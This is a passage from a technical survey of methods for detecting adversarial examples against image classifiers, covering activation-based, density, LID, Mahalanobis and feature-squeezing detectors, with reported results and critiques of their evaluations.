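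Carrara and colleagues used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, 700 of them for training. They attacked the images with L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent, and an iterative method with momentum. They report that the detector recognised images from a variety of these attacks, and describe the results as preliminary. The perturbation limits, from 20/255 to 80/255, were more than ten times the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack needed on ImageNet. The attackers were also unaware of the detector.

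Rounds, Kingsland and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Artifacts*, built a detector that reads every activation layer of an image classifier at once, 91 layers in Xception and 216 in Inception v3. Their "probe block" compresses each layer's activations to between 8 and 32 learned numbers and joins the results into one list, which a second network classifies. The image classifier stays frozen. They trained the detector on several attacks together and reported higher detection rates than several alternatives.

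Unlike most of the studies above, this one gives detection rates at fixed false positive rates. The figures below, from its *Supplementary Information* (2020), are for the most powerful version of the detector on Xception.

| False positive rate | FGSM | C&W ($L_2$) | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 46% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 75% | 65% |

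The detector was trained on all three attacks and took input from every layer, yet at a false positive rate of 1% it missed more than half of the Carlini-Wagner images and most of the DeepFool ones. Smaller perturbations were generally harder to detect. On the 0–255 scale, the average change per colour value was 1.96 for the fast gradient sign method, 1.59 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.10 for DeepFool. On ResNet-50, where DeepFool needed an average change of 0.024, the detector flagged its images no more often than clean ones.

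Rounds and colleagues modified DeepFool so that its attacks would survive being saved as ordinary image files, which requires rounding the pixels to whole numbers. The usual version stops so close to the decision boundary that rounding undoes the attack. In one test, only 2 of 993 images still fooled the classifier after rounding. Rounds and colleagues required the wrong class to lead by a small margin, which they gradually relaxed if the search failed, and at least 91% of the images then survived rounding. These attacks were still the hardest to detect.

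### Activations turned into codes

A detector with smooth outputs gives the attacker a gradient to follow, as Metzen and colleagues had found. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, tried to remove the gradient. They take a late layer of the classifier and round each activation to one of two or four levels, which turns the layer into a code $c$. A support vector machine then compares the code with stored codes $c_i$ from clean and adversarial training images:

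$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\|c-c_i\|^2/2\sigma^2} + b$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the type of image, $\alpha_i$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets how similar two codes must be to count as a match. With two levels, the squared distance is the number of units on which the codes differ. If $\sigma = 1$ and a new code differs from a stored one on 40 units, the corresponding term is about 2 billionths. An attacker who changes the image slightly sees almost no change in $f$, and the rounding removes the remaining slope.

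Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with fast gradient sign, iterative and DeepFool attacks. When training and test images came from the same attack, SafetyNet did about as well as the detector of Metzen and colleagues. It did better than that detector on attacks it had not been trained on. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the rounding, which discards fine detail that a more flexible detector might rely on.

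They also attacked it with full knowledge of the detector. To get a usable gradient, the attacker replaced the rounding with a smooth curve and made $\sigma$ larger. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues describe similar attacks on a detector of the kind Metzen and colleagues had built. This detector apparently lacked the training against changing attacks, since Lu and colleagues wrote that Metzen and colleagues had not studied attackers who know the detector. The table shows the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected.

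| Dataset and attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with confidence check | Metzen-type detector | Metzen-type with confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_0$ | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, $L_0$ | 25.2% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 52.6% |
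| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 26.4% | 15.1% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, fast gradient | 13.0% | 8.3% | 21.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.5% |

The confidence check rejects an image if the second most likely class comes too close to the first. Lu and colleagues added it because they had noticed that adversarial images misclassified with high confidence produced more abnormal activations and were easier to detect. Images just past the decision boundary, such as DeepFool's, were harder to detect, but the classifier's confidence in them was low. The check also rejects about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11% of clean ImageNet images.

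SafetyNet was clearly harder to attack than the other detector on ImageNet, but some of the low success rates reflect weak attacks. In the $L_2$ attack on SafetyNet for CIFAR-10, 70% of the images kept their correct label, although attacks on an undefended classifier almost always succeed. The attack had to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, using a poor approximation of the detector. It may have failed so often because few images do both, or only because the search was bad at finding them.

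Lu and colleagues favour the first reading. They theorise that training controls a network's activations only where there are training images. Elsewhere, a unit may take very large values, and an attacker can move an image into such a region. As the image moves, many ReLU units switch between zero and a positive value, which produces an unfamiliar code. This theory resembles Szegedy and colleagues' idea of rare pockets.

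They also argue that finding an undetected adversarial image is intractable, because the images that produce an acceptable code may form several disconnected regions. The same reasoning would imply that ordinary adversarial examples are intractable to find, since that search isn't convex either, yet attackers find them easily.

SafetyNet was intended to verify that a photograph shows a real scene. A depth camera records how far away each point is, and a classifier checks whether the photograph and the depth map agree. On a sample of 3,200 pairs, 9.7% of the fake pairs passed as real without any attack. An attacker who knew the detector raised this to 16.3%, compared with 26.3% against a Metzen-type detector. SafetyNet also rejected about 9% of the genuine pairs.

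### Detectors that choose their units at random

A defender can hide which detector will check the next image instead of hiding the gradient. Eniser and colleagues' detector, RAID, records the activations of every hidden unit for clean images and their adversarial versions. It discards the units whose average activation hardly differs between the two sets, then trains a simple classifier on a small random selection of the remaining units. In the main experiments, this classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

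Eniser and colleagues tested RAID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six common attacks, from the fast gradient sign method to Carlini-Wagner. They compared it with detectors that measured how surprising an image's activations were and detectors that measured how often small changes to the network altered the image's label. RAID beat them by up to 88%, but that maximum reflects how badly a rival could fail more than how well RAID usually performs. The $L_\infty$ attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on both datasets, and people would easily see changes that large in CIFAR-10 images.

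The extended version, P-RAID, trains a pool of such classifiers, each on its own random selection of units, and picks one at random for each incoming image. The pool can be any size and can include different types of classifier. Eniser and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to fool every classifier in the pool.

They supported this with reasoning rather than an attack. The attacker doesn't actually need to fool every classifier, since an image that fools 60% of the pool gets through 60% of the time. The classifiers also aren't independent, because they all learned to separate the same two sets of images. An attacker could build a similar pool and search for an image that lowers that pool's average score.

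Fisher and colleagues reached the same design from a different starting point. If a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and the attacker has a copy, the attacker can make several thousand adversarial images, run them through the copy, and submit only the few that pass. Only a perfect fixed detector could prevent this. Fisher and colleagues believed theirs was the first randomised detector to address the problem, though RAID had come four years earlier.

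A "neural fingerprint" is the average activation of a small random set $S$ of $d$ units from the last layers:

$$F_S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\in S} a_j(x)$$

For each class $y$, Fisher and colleagues measured how each fingerprint is distributed over clean images of that class and over images of other classes that an attack had pushed into it. They approximated both distributions as normal. When the classifier assigns a new image to class $y$, the detector adds up the evidence from $K$ fingerprints and accepts the image as clean if

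$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(F_{S_i}(x)\mid y)}{P_{\text{attack}}(F_{S_i}(x)\mid y)} > \log \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

Fingerprints that are poor detectors individually can work very well together. Suppose a fingerprint's averages for clean and adversarial images are one standard deviation apart. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detects only 9% of attacks. Combining 20 independent fingerprints of this kind separates the two groups by $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations and raises the detection rate to 98%.

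Fisher and colleagues tested their detector on about a million clean and attacked ImageNet images. They used two networks, Inception v3 and a vision transformer (which has no convolutional layers in the usual sense), and two iterative attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.01. For each class, they sampled 100,000 fingerprints of 50 units and kept the 20 that best separated the training images. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 98.7% and 98.6% of the attacks on Inception v3, and 96.9% and 96.5% of those on the transformer. A version that used only clean images, and flagged fingerprints that were unusual for the predicted class, caught between 93.6% and 97.4%.

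These rates are far better than the probe block's, but the attacks were different. Fisher and colleagues continued each attack until the classifier was at least 70% confident in the wrong class, and Lu and colleagues found such confident examples the easiest to detect. The 20 fingerprints were also the best of 100,000. The defence requires a random draw from a larger bank, which might do somewhat worse.

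Fisher and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. An attacker would not need to know which fingerprints the defender had drawn, even though there are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 50 units out of 2,000. Each fingerprint is an average of units from the same 2,000, so bringing every unit's activation close to its usual value for the target class would bring all the fingerprints close to normal.

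## Density, distance and uncertainty scores

Fisher and colleagues picked their fingerprints from a large random sample. Other researchers started with a hypothesis about how adversarial examples differ from ordinary images, then designed a score to measure that difference. The score may be based on how close an image's activations are to those of known images, or on how much the prediction varies when random parts of the network are removed.

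When a detector uses several scores, the usual way to combine them is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into a probability:

$$p_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ns_n)}}$$

The three best-known detectors of this kind learn the weights $w_i$ from labelled adversarial examples, so they are supervised rather than clean-only, even though their scores compare an image with clean images or use no other images. They have very few parameters, so they are less able than a neural network to memorise the pattern of one attack, but the attacks in the training set still affect the result.

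### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the thin sheet of real images, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. Each class occupies its own part of the sheet. An attack pushes an image off its true class's part and across the decision boundary, but not necessarily onto the predicted class's part. The image may end up far from the predicted class's part, or close to both that part and the boundary. It may also end up close to that part but far from the boundary, in a pocket like those Szegedy and colleagues proposed.

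To catch images that end up far away, Feinman and colleagues estimated how densely clean images of the predicted class surround the new image. They worked in the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in that layer and $X_t$ is the set of training images from the predicted class $t$, the score is

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i\in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

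A low score marks the image as suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near a training image must be to add much to the sum. A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37, one at $2\sigma$ adds 0.018, and one at $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. If $\sigma$ is too small, many clean images fall into gaps between the training images and get low scores. If it is too large, the score hardly varies from image to image.

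Feinman and colleagues tracked the densities for a few MNIST digits at each step of the basic iterative method. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the predicted label changed. The attack therefore moves an image towards the training images of the wrong class. The detector works only if the image stays farther from those training images than real members of that class do. Carlini and Wagner later weakened the detector by adding the density to the attacker's loss.

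### Disagreement under dropout

The second score is meant for images that end up close to the predicted class, where the density may look normal. It requires a network trained with dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Users normally turn dropout off after training. Feinman and colleagues left it on and classified each image $T=50$ times, with different units missing each time. If $\hat y_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average over all runs, the score is

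$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i - \bar y^{\top}\bar y$$

$U$ is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. With two classes, $U$ is 0 if every run gives 0.9 and 0.1. If half the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, each class averages 0.5 and $U = 0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani provided the theoretical support by proving that a network trained with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. Runs with different units dropped should disagree near a decision boundary, because losing a few units can change the label. An image in a pocket far from the boundary may escape both scores.

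Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method, one that stopped at the first wrong label and one that continued for a fixed number of steps. For CIFAR-10, the table shows how often the adversarial image was more suspicious than its original on each score, and the area under the ROC curve for the two scores combined.

| Attack | Higher uncertainty | Lower density | Area, both scores |
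|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at first wrong label | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| C&W ($L_0$) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The continued attack almost always lowered the uncertainty. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, suggest that the attack pushes images so far past the boundary that the network gives the same wrong answer even with half of its units missing. The density score catches these images, which is a good argument for using both scores. For all attacks combined, the area was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

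For each adversarial image, the test also included an image with random changes of equal size, which the detector was supposed to accept. This made the test harder and more informative, because a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every altered image.

Feinman and colleagues criticised Metzen and colleagues' detector for needing adversarial examples in training, and described their own method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. That description fits their two scores but not the detector that combines them. To fit the detector's logistic regression, they made adversarial versions of every correctly classified training image with each of their attacks. The areas in the table therefore measure performance on attacks that the detector was trained on.

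The training attack can even determine whether a detector treats high or low scores as suspicious. When Ma and colleagues fitted a detector to dropout uncertainty using only fast-gradient images, it learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack. Its area under the ROC curve on the continued iterative attack was 0.03, so it almost always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones.

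The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the need for dropout as a drastic limitation, since newer networks often use other techniques to reduce overfitting. Running a network 50 times per image also takes a lot of computation.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density can fail to reflect how an image's neighbours are arranged. In their example, a normal point and an adversarial point each have a kernel density of 0.92 and 50 neighbours at the same average distance. The normal point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions.

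Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this from the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance. If data fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, it takes in eight times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$. The definition is

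$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. In practice Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose a point's nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, and the dimension estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 1.44. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give a higher estimate, about 7.1, because most points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its outer edge. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance changes the density but not the estimate.

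Ma and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial examples have a higher LID than clean images. An attack can change every pixel, so it isn't confined to the few directions in which real images vary. An adversarial example just off the surface near which real images lie should also have neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than images of a single class. They offer this informal argument only to motivate their experiments.

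The detector's training data consisted of clean images in batches of 100, plus an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each. At every layer, the detector estimated each image's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from its nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images, using 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. This gave each image one estimate per layer, or 26 for the CIFAR-10 network. A logistic regression then learned from these estimates to separate the adversarial copies from the clean and noisy images. The number of neighbours was chosen by how well the detector performed on adversarial examples, so that setting was supervised too.

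On CIFAR-10, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of Carlini-Wagner images became distinguishable from that of normal images only at the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and the gap was widest at the output probabilities. This pattern is consistent with Katzir and Elovici's account.

The next table compares LID with the two scores of Feinman and colleagues when detectors are trained and tested on the same attack. Each number is an area under the ROC curve.

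| Attack | CIFAR-10, density and dropout | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density and dropout | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.704 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.976 |
| BIM, stopped at first wrong label | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| BIM, continued | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.889 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| C&W | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.907 | 0.976 |

LID did better in every row, but not always by the "large margins" that Ma and colleagues report for all attacks. On the iterative attack that stops early, the gain on CIFAR-10 was about one point.

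The test set-up may have affected these figures. Ma and colleagues prepared the test images in the same way as the training images, so the 100 clean images used as possible neighbours included the original of each adversarial copy. A detector in use would never have that original. Ma and colleagues also ran the attacks with default settings and called their results preliminary. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that LID is ineffective when an attacker makes the adversarial examples on a different network and relies on transfer.

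### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that accounts for how much clean activations vary in each direction. They assume that the activations $f(x)$ of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The covariance matrix records how widely the activations spread and which of them vary together.

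The reason for expecting Gaussians comes from the form of the network's last layer. Under the assumption, and leaving aside how common each class is, the probability of class $c$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\frac12 (f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)} = e^{-\frac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f}\; e^{\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f-\frac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c}$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. This leaves the softmax of a linear function of $f$, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. Lee and colleagues infer that activations trained for such a layer might be Gaussian. The inference is only suggestive, because other distributions lead to the same formula.

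Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output. This confirms that the means and the covariance matrix describe the classes well. But a detector has to judge images far from every mean, and ordinary test accuracy is little evidence of how the activations behave there.

The means and covariance come from the $N$ clean training images and their labels:

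$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that clean images score higher:

$$M(x) = \max_c\,-(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances 1 and 0.01. An image that lies 0.5 from the class mean on both has a variance-scaled squared distance of $0.25/1 + 0.25/0.01 = 25.25$. An image that lies 0.7 away on the first activation alone has a scaled squared distance of 0.49. Their ordinary distances from the mean are almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel detector used the same scaling, but without class means.

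Sharing one covariance matrix is also necessary in practice when classes are small. CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries, and one estimated from 500 images has no inverse.

Lee and colleagues improved the score in two ways. Before measuring the distance, they move the image slightly towards the nearest class:

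$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$$

The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but its purpose is to raise the score, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments it made clean and abnormal images easier to separate. They also compute a score $M_\ell$ at the end of each main block of the network and combine the scores in the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. They fitted the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on clean, noisy and adversarial images made from 10% of the test set, and chose the step size $\varepsilon$ on the same images.

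The areas below are for ResNet with 34 layers, again with the same attack in training and testing.

| Dataset and score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, density and top probability | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100, density and top probability | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.774 |
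| CIFAR-100, LID | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.853 | 0.918 |

Across two networks, three datasets and four attacks, the Mahalanobis detector had the largest area under the ROC curve in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was DeepFool on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, where LID reached 0.851 and Mahalanobis 0.834.

The first row for each dataset shows a slightly modified version of Feinman and colleagues' detector. Lee and colleagues trained their networks without dropout, so they replaced its dropout score with the probability of the most likely class.

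LID did much worse here than in its original tests. Against Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, its area was 0.989 in Ma and colleagues' tests and 0.822 in Lee and colleagues'. The two groups used different classifiers, which labelled 85% and 94% of clean images correctly, respectively, and different software to produce the attacks. Either difference could explain the gap, which is larger than most of the differences between scores that these papers report.

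Large perturbations also help explain the nearly perfect results on the first two attacks. On ResNet and CIFAR-10, the average $L_\infty$ distortion was 0.25 for FGSM and 0.26 for BIM, compared with 0.08 for Carlini-Wagner. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 to every value is easy to see.

The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner images that the Mahalanobis detector catches at a 5% false positive rate. In the results, 95.8% is the area under the ROC curve, which is a weaker claim. If the scores of clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal spread, an area of 0.958 would mean catching about 79% of attacks at that false positive rate.

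### How much the adversarial examples contribute

In each of the three detectors, clean images define the scores and adversarial examples determine how to combine them.

| Detector | Learned from clean images | Learned with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Reference activations for each class | Weights of the density and dropout scores |
| Ma and colleagues | Reference activations for finding neighbours | Number of neighbours, one weight per layer |
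| Lee and colleagues | Class means and shared covariance | Step size $\varepsilon$, one weight per layer |

Any single score can be made into a detector using only clean images, by setting a threshold that flags, say, the most extreme 1% of them. The Mahalanobis baseline in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) works this way, using the distance to the nearest class as its score.

Lee and colleagues' experiments with images from unfamiliar datasets suggest how much the supervised part adds. They applied a CIFAR-10 network to SVHN house numbers and allowed a false positive rate of 5%. The plain score from the last hidden layer flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. The detector flagged 96.4% after they tuned the step size and layer weights on a sample of house numbers, and 75.8% after they tuned them on fast-gradient images instead. For a CIFAR-100 network, the same switch in tuning images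 reduced the detection rate from 91.9% to 41.9%.

These were among the worst cases. In 13 of 18 combinations of network, training dataset and unfamiliar dataset, the switch lowered performance by less than 5 points or not at all. Still, Lee and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that they can tune the detector using only familiar images, with no loss of performance. Their tuning set included adversarial versions of those images, and performance sometimes fell sharply.

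### Use as baselines in 2026

Researchers still measure new detectors against these scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, modified the Mahalanobis detector by using estimates of the means and covariances that outliers can't easily distort. They also let the covariance differ between classes while keeping a common structure. On CIFAR-10 against FGSM and BIM, the new version matched or beat both LID and the original Mahalanobis detector. The original, which uses a single shared covariance matrix, did better on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which make smaller changes to images. They attribute this to unstable covariance estimates when there are many classes and many activations.

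*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the Mahalanobis detector with a new method based on added noise, using three radiology networks. The Mahalanobis detector was less accurate on all three and raised more false alarms. For one of them, a vision transformer, the experimenters could use only a single layer because using more required too much computation.

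The weakest results come from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests the scores on activations from a frozen vision transformer. The detectors were trained on projected gradient descent attacks and tested on three other sets of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.693 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.689 for kernel density and 0.656 for LID. On STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.732 and LID 0.648. Assuming again that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an area of 0.693 catches about 18% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

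## Detection of attacks absent from the training data

Supervised detectors learn the traces of the attacks in their training sets, so new attacks can get past them. FeatureLens and the detectors of Metzen and colleagues both lost accuracy on some unfamiliar attacks. Adding more attacks to the training set helps only until someone invents a new one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) observes that each defence tends to work against particular kinds of attack and that none works against all of them.

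Detectors trained only on clean images rely on an assumption about what all adversarial examples have in common, rather than on labelled attacks. They can therefore also miss attacks that violate this assumption.

### Eight detectors under the same attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared three supervised and five clean-only detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, against attackers who did not know about the detectors. The supervised detectors were the density-and-dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector of Ma and colleagues, and NSS (natural scene statistics). NSS is a support vector machine that uses 18 numbers describing how each pixel's brightness compares with its surroundings.

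The clean-only group included feature squeezing, MagNet and network invariant checking (NIC), all explained below. The other two, DNR and SFAD, attach extra classifiers to late layers and reject an image if those classifiers predict its class with low confidence. SFAD also rejects an image if the extra classifiers' prediction differs from the original classifier's. Aldahdooh and colleagues designed SFAD themselves.

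The table gives average detection rates against white-box attacks, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Detector | Adversarial examples in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | the attack under test | 53% (2%) | 46% (4%) | 49% (9%) | 31% (2%) |
| LID | the attack under test | 76% (1%) | 67% (10%) | 59% (11%) | 46% (8%) |
| NSS | projected gradient descent | 77% (0%) | 48% (7%) | 54% (0.5%) | 45% (22%) |
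| Feature squeezing | none | 95% (5%) | 44% (5%) | 35% (5%) | 29% (5%) |
| MagNet, detector only | none | 79% (0.2%) | 10% (0.8%) | 40% (0.5%) | 1% (0.9%) |
| DNR | none | 67% (10%) | 27% (10%) | 34% (10%) | not tested |
| SFAD | none | 90% (11%) | 52% (11%) | 50% (11%) | 35% (16%) |
| NIC | none | 99.8% (10%) | 79% (10%) | 86% (10%) | 100% (10%) |

The density-and-dropout and LID detectors had a large advantage because Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained them for every attack on 70% of the images and tested them on the rest. LID still flagged no images for 5 of the 17 white-box attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. LID's training set contains a clean and a noisy image for every adversarial one, so a logistic regression that finds no useful signal is most accurate when it classifies every image as clean.

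Only the NSS row shows how a supervised detector handles unfamiliar white-box attacks. On SVHN, NSS caught 99.95% of adversarial images made by projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255. It caught less than 1% when the same algorithm limited the $L_1$ distortion, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered the detection rate from 93% to between 5% and 11%, close to the rate of about 7% at which NSS flagged clean images.

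The other two detectors failed on adversarial examples made on a different network. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network, identical to the first except for one added dropout layer, and made adversarial examples on it that transferred to the first. Against projected gradient descent at 16/255, the detection rate fell from 99.2% to 0.8% for LID and from 99.9% to 0.3% for density and dropout. SFAD's average detection rate over all such attacks rose from 52% to 66%. They did not run NIC on transferred examples because it was too slow. Lu, Chen and Yu also found that LID fails on transferred examples.

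The ranking also changed between datasets. Feature squeezing came second on MNIST but sixth on CIFAR-10, and MagNet fell from fourth to last. NIC had the highest average against white-box attacks on every dataset. Four black-box attacks were also tested, which added coloured squares, altered a few pixels, rotated and shifted the image, or searched for an adversarial image using only the classifier's labels. Against these, NIC did best on two datasets and SFAD on the other two. SFAD caught 95% of the black-box images on SVHN and 93% on CIFAR-10, where LID caught 89% and NIC 58%.

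These detection rates are hard to compare because the false positive rates differ. Outside MNIST, no detector with a false positive rate below 9% had an average detection rate above 55% against white-box attacks. NIC flags 1 clean image in 10, so if 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the images it flags would be adversarial.

### Predictions before and after simplifying the image

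*Feature Squeezing*, by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, assumes that an adversarial label depends on fine detail that the correct label does not need. If so, simplifying the image should change the classifier's prediction for an adversarial example but hardly affect it for a clean image.

They simplify, or "squeeze", the image in three ways. One rounds each colour value to fewer levels, for example from 256 to 32. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. Non-local smoothing averages a patch with similar patches elsewhere in the picture. The classifier then labels the original and every squeezed copy. If $g(x)$ is its list of class probabilities and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the score is

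$$\max_k \|g(x)-g(s_k(x))\|_1$$

The score is 0 if no squeezer changes the probabilities and 2 if one of them moves all the probability to other classes. Xu and his co-authors set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images score above it.

For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector flags an image if squeezing moves more than 57% of the probability between classes. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 98% probability of "cat" and 2% of "dog". If smoothing changes these to 10% and 90%, the score is $0.88+0.88=1.76$ and the detector flags the image. A change to only 90% and 10% gives a score of 0.16, so the image passes.

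Different squeezers suit different attacks and datasets. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them to two levels removes a change of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. This rounding lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean digits by only 0.1 percentage points and raised its accuracy on $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner images from 0% to 100%. Rounding does little against $L_0$ attacks, but median smoothing removes many of their isolated changes. On CIFAR-10, two-level rounding degraded so many clean images that the detection threshold had to rise to 1.9997, and the detector then caught 1.3% of attacks.

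With the best combination of squeezers for each dataset, the detection rate was 98% on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, at false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of images from every version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 55% from the basic iterative method and 21% from the fast gradient sign method. An attack that minimises distortion usually leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little smoothing can move it back, whereas one that uses all the distortion it is allowed can push the image so far into the wrong class that smoothing does not change the label.

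This largely explains why Aldahdooh and colleagues measured a detection rate of 44% on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same false positive rate. Six of the eleven attacks in the original CIFAR-10 test were versions of Carlini-Wagner, whereas many of theirs used projected gradient descent. At a limit of 16/255, feature squeezing flagged only 0.2% of those images but 5% of clean ones, so the adversarial predictions were more stable than the clean ones. At 8/255, it caught 8% of images made on the classifier itself but 46% of those made on the second network, which presumably had not gone as far past the first network's boundary.

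### Distance to a reconstruction

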